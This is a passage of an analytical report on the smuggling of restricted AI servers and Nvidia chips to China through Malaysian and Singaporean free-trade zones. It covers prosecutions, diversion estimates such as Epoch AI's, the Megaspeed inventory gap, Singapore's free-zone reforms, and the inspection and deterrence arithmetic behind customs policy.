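Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), which dates the court filing to 9 October. His plea makes the existence of a conspiracy much harder to dispute, but it doesn't establish what anyone else knew. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

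On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao and keeps Liaw and Chang as defendants. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. The allegation gives the case a Singapore connection that the March announcement did not have.

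### The arrest of Earthmade Computer's owner

On 1 October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer in California, two days after a grand jury indicted him. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) says that he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle servers to China. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. If prosecutors can prove that sale, the case would look more like the state procurement that the controls were written to prevent than like ordinary commercial smuggling.

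The alleged route ran through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. The charges are conspiracy to violate export controls, outbound smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that Lui ordered 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million in one transaction, and that two shipping firms in Malaysia allegedly paid Earthmade over $176 million from January to October 2024.

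Shipping companies normally earn a fee for moving goods, so it is strange that two of them allegedly paid the seller more than half the value of the whole scheme. In the ALX case, by contrast, the forwarders received the goods and Chinese companies paid. A bank could notice either pattern without knowing anything about chips.

The reported allegations concern shipping companies based in Malaysia and do not include any claim that the servers were in a free zone. The department published its account just after Lui's arrest, and there has been no verdict in the two months since.

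### How the cases came to light

The authorities acted much faster in some cases than in others. The table shows the delay between the last shipment, statement or period dated by the authorities and the first charges. The KLIA seizures are included for comparison.

| Case | Alleged conduct | First charges or seizure | Delay | Known lead or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | November 2023 to February 2025 | February 2025 | Under a month | Anonymous tip |
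| ALX Solutions | October 2022 to July 2025 | August 2025 | About a month | Export records, payments and an overseas check |
| Super Micro-linked | 2024 to 2025 | March 2026 | About 10 months | Original lead not disclosed; messages and camera footage |
| Earthmade | 2023 to 2024 | September 2026 | At least 21 months | Original lead not disclosed; payment records |
| KLIA | June and October 2026 | Same day | None | Customs inspection; reason not disclosed |

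The short delays in the first two rows make enforcement look faster than it was, because both investigations involved conduct that had allegedly been going on for a long time. In the ALX case, agents made the arrests almost three years after the first shipments. A buyer in China who received a server in early 2024 could have used it for more than two years before prosecutors charged Lui.

The evidence in an indictment also does not reliably show what started an investigation. Agents may begin with an informant and collect bank records afterwards, and prosecutors have no reason to publish the informant's role. Only Singapore has said plainly what prompted its inquiry. Of the five, only the Malaysian cases are known to have involved a customs officer finding the servers before they left for the next country.

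All three American cases involve goods connected to American territory. Two of the companies were in California, and the goods in the quantified shipments in the Super Micro-linked case were assembled in the United States. Exporting such goods creates filings and involves American bank accounts and employees whom the FBI can arrest. American investigators would find far less evidence of a sale of Taiwanese-made servers between two Asian companies, so the lack of a comparable prosecution is weak evidence that such sales are rare. A lack of references to free zones in prosecutions is likewise weak evidence that they are rarely used, because prosecutors can prove an export offence without showing that a warehouse was in one, and may omit that detail even when they know it.

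More cases over old shipments are likely. American prosecutors generally have five years to bring such charges, so an indictment over servers that left California in late 2024 could still come in 2029.

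## How much hardware is diverted, and how it is measured

Court cases are a poor guide to the total because they cover only the diversion that investigators have found. Researchers have used several other methods, with results ranging from about $13 million of chips over three years to roughly a thousand times as much. Some methods count only shipments that left a clear trace, while others try to estimate the shipments that didn't. None measures diversion through free zones separately.

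### Shipment records

Customs declarations from some countries end up in commercial databases, where researchers can search them for the names of restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit in Washington that investigates illicit networks, found 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each. This average is less than the customs value of one server from the October seizure at KLIA.

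All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group of open-source investigators, did a similar search and found six shipments worth a total of $642,060. In two of them, a Vietnamese company sent 8 and 16 Nvidia A100 chips to a company in Hong Kong.

C4ADS counted only chips that the shipping documents name explicitly, and says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. A search for "A100" would miss servers declared as "electronic components", like those at KLIA. The two KLIA consignments were together worth nearly twice as much as all 50 shipments in the C4ADS data.

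The missing shipments are probably not random. Someone sending $12 million of servers has more reason to be vague about the contents than someone sending eight chips, who may not bother to disguise them or may not know the rules. Multiplying the C4ADS total by some factor would therefore not give a reliable estimate. The C4ADS summary also lists routes by country, without placing any shipment in a free zone.

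Other researchers have studied purchases by Chinese buyers. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Costello (2026), at the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. These records are good evidence that restricted chips reach China, but a contract between a university and a local reseller is unlikely to name the transit airport.

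### National trade statistics

National statistics, by contrast, cover nearly all declared trade but show very little about any one consignment. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. The steep growth began in December 2023, shortly after the United States tightened its chip controls.

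The tariff heading behind these figures also covers laptops, but Malaysian demand for laptops can't explain a 550-fold increase in two years, so most of the growth is probably AI servers. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* puts Taiwan's exports of graphics processors to Malaysia at $3.6 billion in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $6.45 billion for the first four months. The figures are consistent, but they all seem to come from the Taiwanese government's data, so they don't corroborate one another.

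Comparable figures for 2026 are scarce. *The Data Center Empire in Malaysia* (2026), a newsletter post, estimates that Singapore and Malaysia together imported $13 billion to $15 billion of Nvidia processors in the first four months of the year. According to the post, most of Singapore's share probably went on by road to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, so adding the two countries' import figures could count the same processors twice. The 2025 figure excludes Singapore, so Malaysia's growth rate can't be calculated from the two years' figures.

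Some growth in exports to Malaysia would be normal even without smuggling, since Taiwan's total exports rose 44.2% in the first eight months of 2026, according to Business Today's *Taiwan’s Surging Exports Spillover To Malaysia’s E&E Sector* (2026). Future figures will be harder to interpret, because the new American licence requirement and the pause in shipments that TechSpot reported should reduce exports to Malaysia whether or not smuggling falls.

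#### Mirror statistics and free zones

Analysts sometimes look for missing goods in mirror statistics, which compare what one country reports sending with what its partner reports receiving. Small gaps are normal because importers usually include freight and insurance in the value, and because goods that leave in March may arrive in April. Free zones can cause much larger gaps.

Under the general trade system, which the United Nations recommends, a country counts goods as imports when they enter its territory, including its free zones. Under the special trade system, it leaves out some or all of the zones. Both systems exclude goods that are only in transit.

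Suppose Taiwan reports $100 million of server exports to Malaysia. Data centres take $60 million, $25 million is stored in a free zone and later flown abroad, and the remaining $15 million only passes through. Malaysia would report imports of $85 million under the general system, or $60 million under a special system that left out all its zones. The same trade would therefore show a gap of $15 million under the general system and $40 million under the special one.

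Neither gap measures diversion. The goods in storage or passing through may all be lawful, while servers may have been diverted from the $60 million that data centres properly imported. The June servers at KLIA, apparently declared as transit goods, might never have appeared in Malaysian import figures.

China's import statistics are little help in measuring diversion because they record goods by country of origin. A Taiwanese server that arrives in Shanghai from Kuala Lumpur and is honestly declared counts as an import from Taiwan. Malaysia's trade balance doesn't show diversion either. The Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics* (2026) reports a surplus of RM40.4 billion for May 2026, but a server that enters and leaves at the same price adds equally to imports and exports, which leaves the surplus unchanged.

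#### Data centres as the explanation

Data centres could account for most of the server imports. Servers are usually the most expensive part of an AI data centre, so imports of $6.45 billion in four months are not out of proportion to the nearly $100 billion invested in the country's data centres since 2021.

A single project can also shift the monthly figures. *ByteDance Orders 36,000 Nvidia B200 Chips; VCI Global Launches GPU Treasury*, a market-news summary, describes a plan for 36,000 chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Malaysian records imply a price of roughly $45,000 a chip for a newer Nvidia model in late 2025. At that price, the ByteDance chips would cost about $1.6 billion, which is most of Taiwan's March 2025 total.

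Some lawful imports are also re-exported. Fortune (2025) reported that the Malaysian company NationGate assembles Nvidia processors into servers and that its sales rose 720% in 2024, to RM5.3 billion. Processors that arrive from Taiwan and leave Malaysia inside a NationGate server are ordinary manufacturing trade.

Electricity use would be a fairer test of diversion than trade figures. The newsletter post estimates that the processors imported in early 2026 were enough for data centres drawing 0.5 to 0.7 gigawatts. If the servers are running in Malaysia, electricity demand from data centres should rise by about that much once the buildings are finished. A large and lasting shortfall would be suspicious, but it wouldn't show where the servers had gone.

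In March 2025 Malaysia's then trade minister, Tengku Zafrul, said Washington wanted his government to make sure that servers reached their intended data centres and did "not suddenly move to another ship" (Taipei Times, 2025). Import statistics can't show whether servers reach those data centres, because they record only their arrival in the country.

### Estimates of the total

The most detailed public estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity.

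An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, so older chips count as less than one. Fortune (2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors said 400 A100 chips went to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Epoch counts those chips as 126 H100-equivalents.

Epoch combined two estimates. For one, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted this figure down for claims that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and up for undetected cases. Its model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the total.

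A single calculation with middle values gives a good idea of how the simulation works:

1. Two cases supply 252,000 of the 282,000: the one linked to Super Micro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000). Epoch assumes that between half and all of the first went to China, and between none and all of the second. Taking three-quarters of the first, half of the second and all the smaller cases gives about 191,000.
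2. Epoch's middle value for the accuracy of the reports is 80%, which reduces the figure to about 153,000.
3. Its middle value for the share of diversion that anyone detects is about 25%. Dividing by that gives about 612,000.

Epoch's own median on this side is 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the last step gives about 1.5 million at 10% and about 190,000 at 80%, so the guess about detection accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty. Little evidence supports that guess, which Epoch based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch gives its upper limit as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note.

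The starting figures are uncertain too. Prosecutors in the Super Micro-linked case gave a dollar value for only some of the servers sent to China, $510 million worth, and Epoch inferred the rest from the indictment's statement that most of the buyer's servers went there. Half of the Megaspeed figure adds about 180,000 to the calculation above, because the last step multiplies every alleged chip by four.

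Epoch's other estimate starts with the grey market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. It multiplies the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use these sellers. The median is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

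Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer, so adding the estimates of these two stages would count it twice. Epoch took a weighted average that favors the diversion estimate. The average has a narrower range than either estimate, which is reasonable if their errors are independent, but they are only partly independent because five of the smaller cases appear in both sets of evidence.

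The two largest entries in the list of allegations may also partly overlap, which would mean some hardware is counted twice. In April 2026 Epoch treated Megaspeed and the buyer in the Super Micro-linked case as separate companies, but the newer indictment connects Megaspeed with that case.

Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued that smuggling was already significantly undermining the American controls. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch's median for that year is 169,000. The similarity between the two medians is weak evidence for either, because Epoch modelled its grey-market estimate on the CNAS method and used some of the same inputs.

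None of these models includes the route as a variable, so a chip that spent a month in a free-trade zone counts the same as one carried straight to Hong Kong in a suitcase.

### Megaspeed's missing processors

Counting one company's hardware avoids guessing at the size of a whole market. Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and Bloomberg used customs data from both countries to add up its imports. From 2023 to November 2025, the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing about 136,000 processors, according to Thairath Online. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) gives a range of $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion.

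The $4.6 billion is the value of everything Megaspeed imported, and most of it seems to be accounted for. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch, reported that Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed hardware equivalent to about 86,000 processors. That is about 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed imported, a difference worth roughly $1.7 billion at the average import price.

Nvidia has said the hardware isn't missing, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. The company told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses, which held the missing hardware, but did not give a number. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

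Bloomberg also found that Nvidia, in a count it gave US officials, had undercounted the chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners by 50,000. The two figures may describe the same gap, so adding them together could count the same chips twice.

Part of the gap could be chips that arrived after Nvidia's count. Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, even though Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company five months earlier. If the import total includes these chips and they arrived after the count, they would make up about a third of the missing processors.

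Storage could explain more of it. A count of racks in data centres would leave out servers held in a free zone or a warehouse, so they would appear to be missing. Bloomberg's total comes from import records, so it doesn't show whether any of the hardware later left the country.

Megaspeed denies smuggling. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), the company said that BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it and that there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers. Nvidia has called the allegations "debunked". In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A published census with serial numbers would be far better evidence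 than anything now available.

The American government has not endorsed the figure of 50,000. In a joint statement of 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed a criminal investigation but did not say how many chips were diverted. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that BIS blacklisted Megaspeed a week later, along with six other entities in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. That wording covers what the companies might do as well as what they may have done, so it is not a finding that the missing processors went to China.

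A physical count can miss diverted servers if the machines counted are replicas. Prosecutors allege that this happened in August 2025, when Super Micro's staff counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The same article mentions an indictment in Taiwan alleging that 74 of 130 servers entered China. Few public allegations give both the number of servers bought and the number diverted.

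### Evidence from counterfeit goods

Free zones have a poor reputation among customs investigators, mostly because of goods other than AI chips. The OECD's *Trade in Counterfeit Goods and Free Trade Zones* examined the statistical link between zones and trade in fakes. It argues that light regulation can attract criminals and that zones can facilitate counterfeiting, smuggling and money laundering.

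This kind of correlation is hard to interpret even for counterfeits. Governments tend to put zones in busy ports, which handle more goods of every sort, including fakes. Some countries may also have both many zones and many factories that make fakes, without one causing the other.

Evidence about counterfeit goods is still harder to apply to chips. Counterfeiters can use a zone to put false labels on cheap products or split them into small parcels, and they have many factories and buyers to choose from. AI servers are genuine products from a few manufacturers. Each has a serial number and can cost as much as a house in some countries. A smuggler uses a zone mainly to break the link between the waybill for the shipment in and the waybill for the shipment out.

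Chip diversion also lacks comparable data. Estimates of trade in fakes rely heavily on seizures by customs officers in destination countries, which have their own reasons to stop the goods. Chinese customs officers have little reason to seize an American-designed chip for breaking American law. The OECD study makes it plausible that smugglers of AI chips would use zones, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

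### The KLIA seizures in proportion

The table lists these figures alongside the roughly $25 million of servers seized at KLIA. Epoch gives its estimate in chips, about 466,000 over 2024 and 2025. The dollar range multiplies that number by $25,000 to $31,000 a chip, based on prices implied by two of the cases on Epoch's list.

| Measure | Period | Value | Compared with the KLIA seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
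| C4ADS's 50 shipments | 2023 to 2025 | $13.4 million | About half |
| KLIA seizures | June and October 2026 | $25 million | – |
| Megaspeed's unexplained gap | 2023 to November 2025 | $1.7 billion | About 70 times |
| Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia, mostly lawful as far as anyone knows | March 2025 | $1.87 billion | About 75 times |
| Epoch AI's estimate of all smuggling to China | 2024 and 2025 | $12 billion to $15 billion | About 500 to 600 times |

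Epoch's median estimate for 2025 alone is 280,000 chips, or about 770 a day. If each server held four to eight chips, the two KLIA seizures together equaled between half a day and a day of the estimated flow.

The comparison suggests that, if Epoch's estimate is even roughly right, seizures on this scale have hardly affected China's supply. It does not show that customs intercepted only a fraction of one per cent of the smuggling through KLIA, because the estimate covers earlier years and every route into China, and the seized servers may have been bound for somewhere else.

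No public source separately reports the share of diverted hardware that passes through free zones. The evidence above would look much the same whether that share was most of the hardware or almost none.

Better records of movements through zones would narrow the range. For each consignment of servers, researchers would need the serial numbers, the declared destination, and the dates and waybills for arrival and departure. They could then count the servers that passed through a zone. To find out how many were diverted, they would also need proof of where the servers ended up, such as serial numbers that match a data centre's inventory.

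Prosecutors could state where each diverted server in past cases was stored and whether the warehouse was in a free-trade zone. This would show what share of the servers in detected cases were stored in zones, but the share in undetected cases may differ.

Random inspections would also cover cases that otherwise go undetected, if customs published the searches that found nothing. If officers opened 300 randomly chosen server consignments leaving a zone and found no false declarations, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. They would have to choose from all outgoing freight, because a list of declared servers would leave out servers labelled as components.

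## What customs authorities and zone operators can change

Random inspections would help measure diversion, but to stop it, officers need to know which crates to open before the aircraft leaves. Most proposals for free zones would either give officers that information or make zone operators and forwarders help find it. Singapore has been trying both since March 2024, when its amended Free Trade Zones Act took effect.

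### Singapore's reform

Singapore has ten free zones, mainly at its port and airport. In *Second Reading Speech by Senior Minister of State for Finance*, Chee (2023) told Parliament of growing concern that criminals around the world were using such zones for weapons proliferation, environmental crime and money laundering. They might, for example, falsify a manifest or swap lawful goods for contraband before re-export.

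The most important change concerned transhipment. Customs used to receive details of imports, exports and transhipments of controlled goods, but not of other transhipments. Falsely described servers could therefore change ships without a declaration to customs. The amended Act requires details of all transhipped goods. The shipping agent or air cargo agent takes these details from the bill of lading or air waybill and gives them to the cargo handler in the zone, who forwards them to customs.

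The Act also introduced licences for zone operators. Before the reform, other agencies reportedly relied on informal talks with an operator when something in its zone worried them (Moiseienko, Reid and Chase, 2020, *Improving Governance and Tackling Crime in Free-Trade Zones*, a RUSI report on Singapore and three other countries). Customs can now set conditions for a licence and suspend or revoke it. Under the bill, as published on Singapore Statutes Online, the conditions can require an operator to monitor what happens in the zone, control sub-leasing and refuse entry to anyone on a list of prohibited persons. Customs can list people it reasonably believes to have committed fraud, even abroad. Officers can enter and search a zone at any time.

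For AI servers, the main weakness is that the data rules do not yet cover air cargo. Singapore Customs temporarily exempted air cargo handlers and agents while it explored the necessary computer links, according to *Implementation of Revised Free Trade Zones Regime from 1 March 2024*, a note by the law firm Rajah & Tann. The agency's own description of the regime, *Trade Security In Singapore*, mentions only shipping agents, so the exemption is probably still in place. Customs had told the main air cargo firms about the change by October 2023 (Rajah & Tann, 2023), so lack of warning can't explain the delay.

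The rules for sea cargo show what extending them to aircraft might achieve. Singapore Customs' circular *Updates on the Implementation of the Revised Free Trade Zones (FTZ) Regime* (2024) makes the shipper, description, weight and quantity mandatory. Agents have to give the consignee and tariff code only if the bill of lading contains them, and need not look for them in the invoice or packing list. They do not have to give the value. If one carrier brings the goods in and another takes them out, each carrier's agent files separately. The same rules for air cargo would not have revealed the Mumbai buyer in the earlier example or connected the two flights.

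Filing deadlines also limit what customs can do. On long sea routes, agents must file inward data 12 hours before the ship berths, but they have until 24 hours after departure to file export data, according to the logistics site JCtrans. Customs can use data filed after departure to investigate a company, but not to stop the goods from leaving.

Singapore Customs says the reform has helped. In *Our Customs Journey in 2024*, its director-general writes that the reform "sharpened our visibility over cargo movements". In a press release, Singapore Customs (2025) said that its work against illicit trade had "borne fruit", and reported 20,131 cases of untaxed tobacco in 2024, up from 14,510 in 2023. That 39% rise is weak evidence for the reform because it covers the whole country and could reflect more smuggling or more checks on travellers. There appear to be no published figures on seizures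 in the zones before and after March 2024. Singapore's largest server case began with an anonymous tip, a year after the Act came into force.

### Duties for zone operators and forwarders

A zone operator controls the gates and leases, and a forwarder usually has the customer's instructions. Both are likely to notice things that customs can't see in a manifest, such as a tenant with no staff or a customer who keeps changing the destination. Laws that require operators and forwarders to keep records and report suspicions give customs access to that information.

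Without such duties, a forwarder may be legally safer if it does not ask what it is shipping. Moiseienko and colleagues describe a case in which Singapore customs seized 15,000 counterfeit Burberry handbags on their way from China to Indonesia. Burberry sued the forwarder, whose paperwork listed household goods and general merchandise. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2019 that the forwarder had not infringed the trademark, because it did not know the shipment contained branded goods.

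Singapore now requires cargo handlers to report goods they have reason to suspect of breaking any of its laws. The maximum fine for not reporting is S$5,000 (about US$3,900), or 0.03% of the value of a $12 million consignment. Failing to pass on cargo data can bring a fine of S$10,000 or a year in prison, but Singapore Statutes Online's *Free Trade Zones (Composition of Offences) Regulations 2024* (2024) lets customs settle both offences without a prosecution. Losing its licence would be a much greater threat to a zone operator than these fines.

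Singapore already has a stricter model for luxury goods. Some warehouses there can store imports without paying goods and services tax. To prevent money laundering, those that store precious stones, precious metals, art, antiques or watches must find out who owns or controls the goods, check those people's identities and keep the information up to date. A government could add AI servers to such a list and apply it inside free zones, since a single server can be worth more than most watches. Warehouse keepers would then have to know who owns the servers as well as which forwarder delivered them.

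The main objection is cost. In *Speech by Mr Neil Parekh Nimil Rajnikant, Nominated Member of Parliament*, Parekh warned that small firms might lack the capability and resources to take a more active role in enforcement and would need longer to adjust. Limiting the duty to high-value computing equipment would avoid most of this problem, because few small warehouses store such equipment. A forwarder paid a few thousand dollars to handle $12 million of servers can reasonably spend an hour checking who owns them.

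Dishonest firms are harder to deal with. A forwarder who is part of the scheme will file a record that looks in order but names a false owner. Moiseienko and colleagues also heard that some importers in Singapore were new shell companies whose owners dissolved them as soon as customs stopped a shipment. Identity checks make such companies more expensive to use and give investigators a name to pursue, but they can't replace inspections.

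### Earlier data and automatic permit checks

Governments already collect air cargo data before loading, mostly to find bombs. The United States has required it for inbound flights since 2018, and the European Union for all inbound air cargo since 2023. The airline or forwarder reports the shipper, consignee, description, weight and number of pieces, and officials can ask questions or order a scan before the cargo goes on board.

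Flights leaving the zone matter most for diversion. A hub could require the same data, plus the value, model number and final consignee, 24 hours before each of these flights. This would close the gap left by Singapore's sea rules, which accept export data after departure. Many airlines and forwarders already have the software because they serve the United States or Europe, so most of the cost would fall on smaller firms and on the customs agency that reads the messages.

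An objection from air cargo firms that their business depends on speed would apply mainly to goods that move straight from one aircraft to another, and a government could set a shorter deadline for those transfers. One person interviewed by Moiseienko and colleagues said that the rapid turnaround of freight at Singapore's airport zone made it difficult for customs to control. Servers that have been held for three weeks until network switches arrive can be held for one more day. An owner who has not found a buyer could leave the consignee blank on arrival, as long as the system blocked the export until somebody filled it in.

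Customs could use the same message to check permits. The exporter would enter a permit number, and the customs system would look it up in the licensing agency's database. The system would compare the product, consignee and destination, subtract the quantity from what the permit still allowed, and send the airline an instruction not to load the goods if anything failed to match. This would catch forged permits, and real ones used twice, without an officer having to spot them. The American export filing system already compares licence numbers with BIS's records.

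A smuggler who calls the servers "electronic components" would never enter a permit number, so the check would miss the kind of case alleged at KLIA. One remedy is to require a model number for every heavy or valuable electronics consignment, along with either a permit number or a statement that no permit is needed. A false model number is much easier to prove in court than a vague description. For the check to work in Malaysia, Directive No. 1/2025 would also have to be redrafted so that exporters know whether they need a permit.

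### A separate code for AI servers

Honest exporters of AI servers use the same tariff code as exporters of office servers. A separate code would let customs see the lawful trade in AI servers, which would help them notice shipments missing from it.

Governments can act without waiting for the international tariff code to change. Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan could each add the same national digits to the code for servers containing processors above a set performance level, and review the threshold every year.

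The software for this change would cost little, but traders would have more work because they would need to find out whether each model qualified. Singapore has reduced that burden with a search tool that suggests tariff and licensing codes from a plain-language description. In its report for 2025, Singapore Customs says the tool saves 10 to 60 minutes per search, and more for complex products.

A dishonest exporter would use the wrong code, but manufacturers usually have no reason to lie, so the code would be most useful at the factory. Suppose Taiwan recorded 1,000 AI servers leaving for Malaysia in a month. If Malaysia recorded 850 entering the country, 60 leaving a zone under the same code and 50 still in storage, 40 would be unaccounted for. Some of those might have arrived late or only passed through, but officials would have a number to investigate, which they cannot get from the present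 statistics.

### Matching crates across flights and borders

To find those 40 servers, customs would need to identify individual machines. The manufacturer could send a list of serial numbers with each consignment and label every crate so it could be matched to the list. The zone operator would scan the labels when the crates arrived and when they left. In the example of the Mumbai buyer, customs could then connect the crates that arrived from Taipei with those that left three weeks later.

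At two minutes a crate, scanning 30 crates in and out would take two hours. Persuading manufacturers in several countries to use one format would be harder. An international treaty on illicit cigarettes is a useful precedent, because it requires unique markings on packs so that officials can trace them. There are fewer makers of AI servers than of cigarettes, and each server is worth as much as thousands of cartons.

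Labels are a weak point, however, because criminals can forge documents and use zones to repackage or relabel goods, as Andrea Viski and Quentin Michel explain in a 2016 article on free zones quoted in CRDF Global's *Benefits and Challenges of Special Economic Zones*. A scan of the outside of a crate would not reveal that somebody had replaced the server inside. Officers would have to open a random sample of crates and compare the machines with the manufacturer's list. A match would prove only that the same servers had left, so customs would still have to ask the next country whether they had arrived.

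Singapore has some of the legal basis for asking. The *Free Trade Zones (Data Sharing) Regulations 2024* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2024) list international agreements, including a customs assistance agreement with the United States and trade agreements with the European Union and the United Kingdom. Such agreements let officials share data but do not require them to do so routinely. For a routine exchange, each customs service would need to send a message when servers left and a reply when they arrived.

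Companies worry that such exchanges would expose their prices and customers, but officials need only the serial numbers, dates and next declared country to match records. They could request the rest only if they found a discrepancy. A smuggler could choose a destination country whose authorities never reply, but a lawful buyer there could confirm delivery itself, and customs could treat repeated silence as a reason to inspect the sender's next consignment.

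### How many inspections each seizure would take

Better data is useful only if it reduces the number of crates that officers have to open. A worked example shows how much difference it could make. Every figure in it is an assumption, except that its size is close to the 197,486 transhipment permits in Singapore Customs' *Yearly Trade Facilitation Statistics* for the 2025 financial year:

- A hub handles 200,000 consignments a year that arrive from abroad and leave again.
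- Of these, 40 contain AI servers on their way to a prohibited buyer, or one in 5,000.
- Customs flags every consignment worth more than $1,000 per kilogram. The servers in the earlier example were worth about $2,700 per kilogram.
- The flag picks up 80% of the diverted consignments and 1% of the honest ones, which might be phones, jewellery, medicines or lawful servers.
- Officers who open a diverted consignment always recognise it.

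The flag selects 32 diverted consignments and about 2,000 legitimate ones. Officers would therefore make about 64 inspections for each seizure, compared with 5,000 if they chose at random. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption.

| Method or change | Inspections a year | Seizures a year | Inspections per seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag as described | 2,032 | 32 | 64 |
| Only 4 diverted consignments a year | 2,003 | 3 | 626 |
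| False values, so the flag picks up only 20% | 2,008 | 8 | 251 |
| Document check before opening any crate | 229 | 29 | 8 |

In the last row, officers first ask for the invoice, permit and buyer's confirmation. The example assumes this clears 90% of honest consignments and 10% of diverted ones, whose forged documents go undetected. Asking for documents is so effective because nearly all flagged consignments are honest and most honest traders can supply them quickly.

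The second row may be more realistic for a single airport, since only two AI server seizures at KLIA in 2026 are publicly known. At 626 inspections per seizure, officers would go months without finding anything, and their managers might well move them to other work. Customs could keep the flag worthwhile by also using it for other valuable contraband.

The assumption that the flag misses only 20% of diverted consignments is optimistic, because it requires declared values to be truthful. A hub also couldn't use this flag with the data that Singapore requires for sea cargo, because those data don't include the value.

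#### Staff and delay

Suppose each inspection takes two officers two hours. The 2,032 inspections in the first row would take about 8,100 officer-hours a year, or four to five full-time officers. With the document check, the number of inspections would fall to 229, which would take about 900 officer-hours. If each of the 2,032 document checks took one officer half an hour, the total would be about 1,900 officer-hours, or roughly one full-time officer. Even a small customs office could manage that, though finding someone who can read a server's specifications overnight may be more difficult.

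The cost of delay depends on the goods. At 8% annual interest, holding $12 million of servers for a day costs about $2,600 in financing, or 0.02% of their value. A missed flight or an idle data hall would cost more, but the cost is still small compared with that of holding flowers or fish for a day. A flag based on value per kilogram would almost never select flowers or fish.

Sea ports have a stronger case against extra inspections than airports do. One expert told Moiseienko and colleagues that inspecting just ten more containers a day would considerably disrupt trade. The flag in the example would select fewer than six air consignments a day, and opening a crate is less work than emptying a 12-metre container.

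Customs can also inspect companies with a good record less often. Under an arrangement among Southeast Asian countries, firms that one customs service has certified as trusted traders get easier treatment from the others. Malaysia and Singapore joined in August 2024 and Vietnam in June 2026, according to Singapore Customs' *Implementation of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) Authorised Economic Operator* (2026). Moiseienko and colleagues warn that standards for this status vary between countries. A smuggler would also gain a lot by using a trusted forwarder, so customs should still inspect some of these firms' shipments.

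### What seizure rate would deter smugglers

Seizures also matter if the risk of losing the goods deters people from sending them. A simple calculation shows how high that risk has to be.

Suppose a smuggler buys servers for a price V and can resell them for V(1 + m), where m is the markup. If p is the probability of losing them on the way, the smuggler's average profit is:

(1 − p) × V(1 + m) − V

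The smuggler's profit falls to zero when p, the share of consignments lost, equals m/(1 + m), where m is the markup. An industry executive told The Economist in 2025 that banned Nvidia chips were selling at a markup of 30% to 50%. The smuggler would break even at a 30% markup if 23% of consignments were lost, and at a 50% markup if 33% were lost.

A $12 million consignment sold at a 50% markup earns a profit of $6 million. If customs seizes one consignment in ten, the average profit per consignment is still $4.2 million, so a loss like the one at KLIA in June may not stop a network from trying again.

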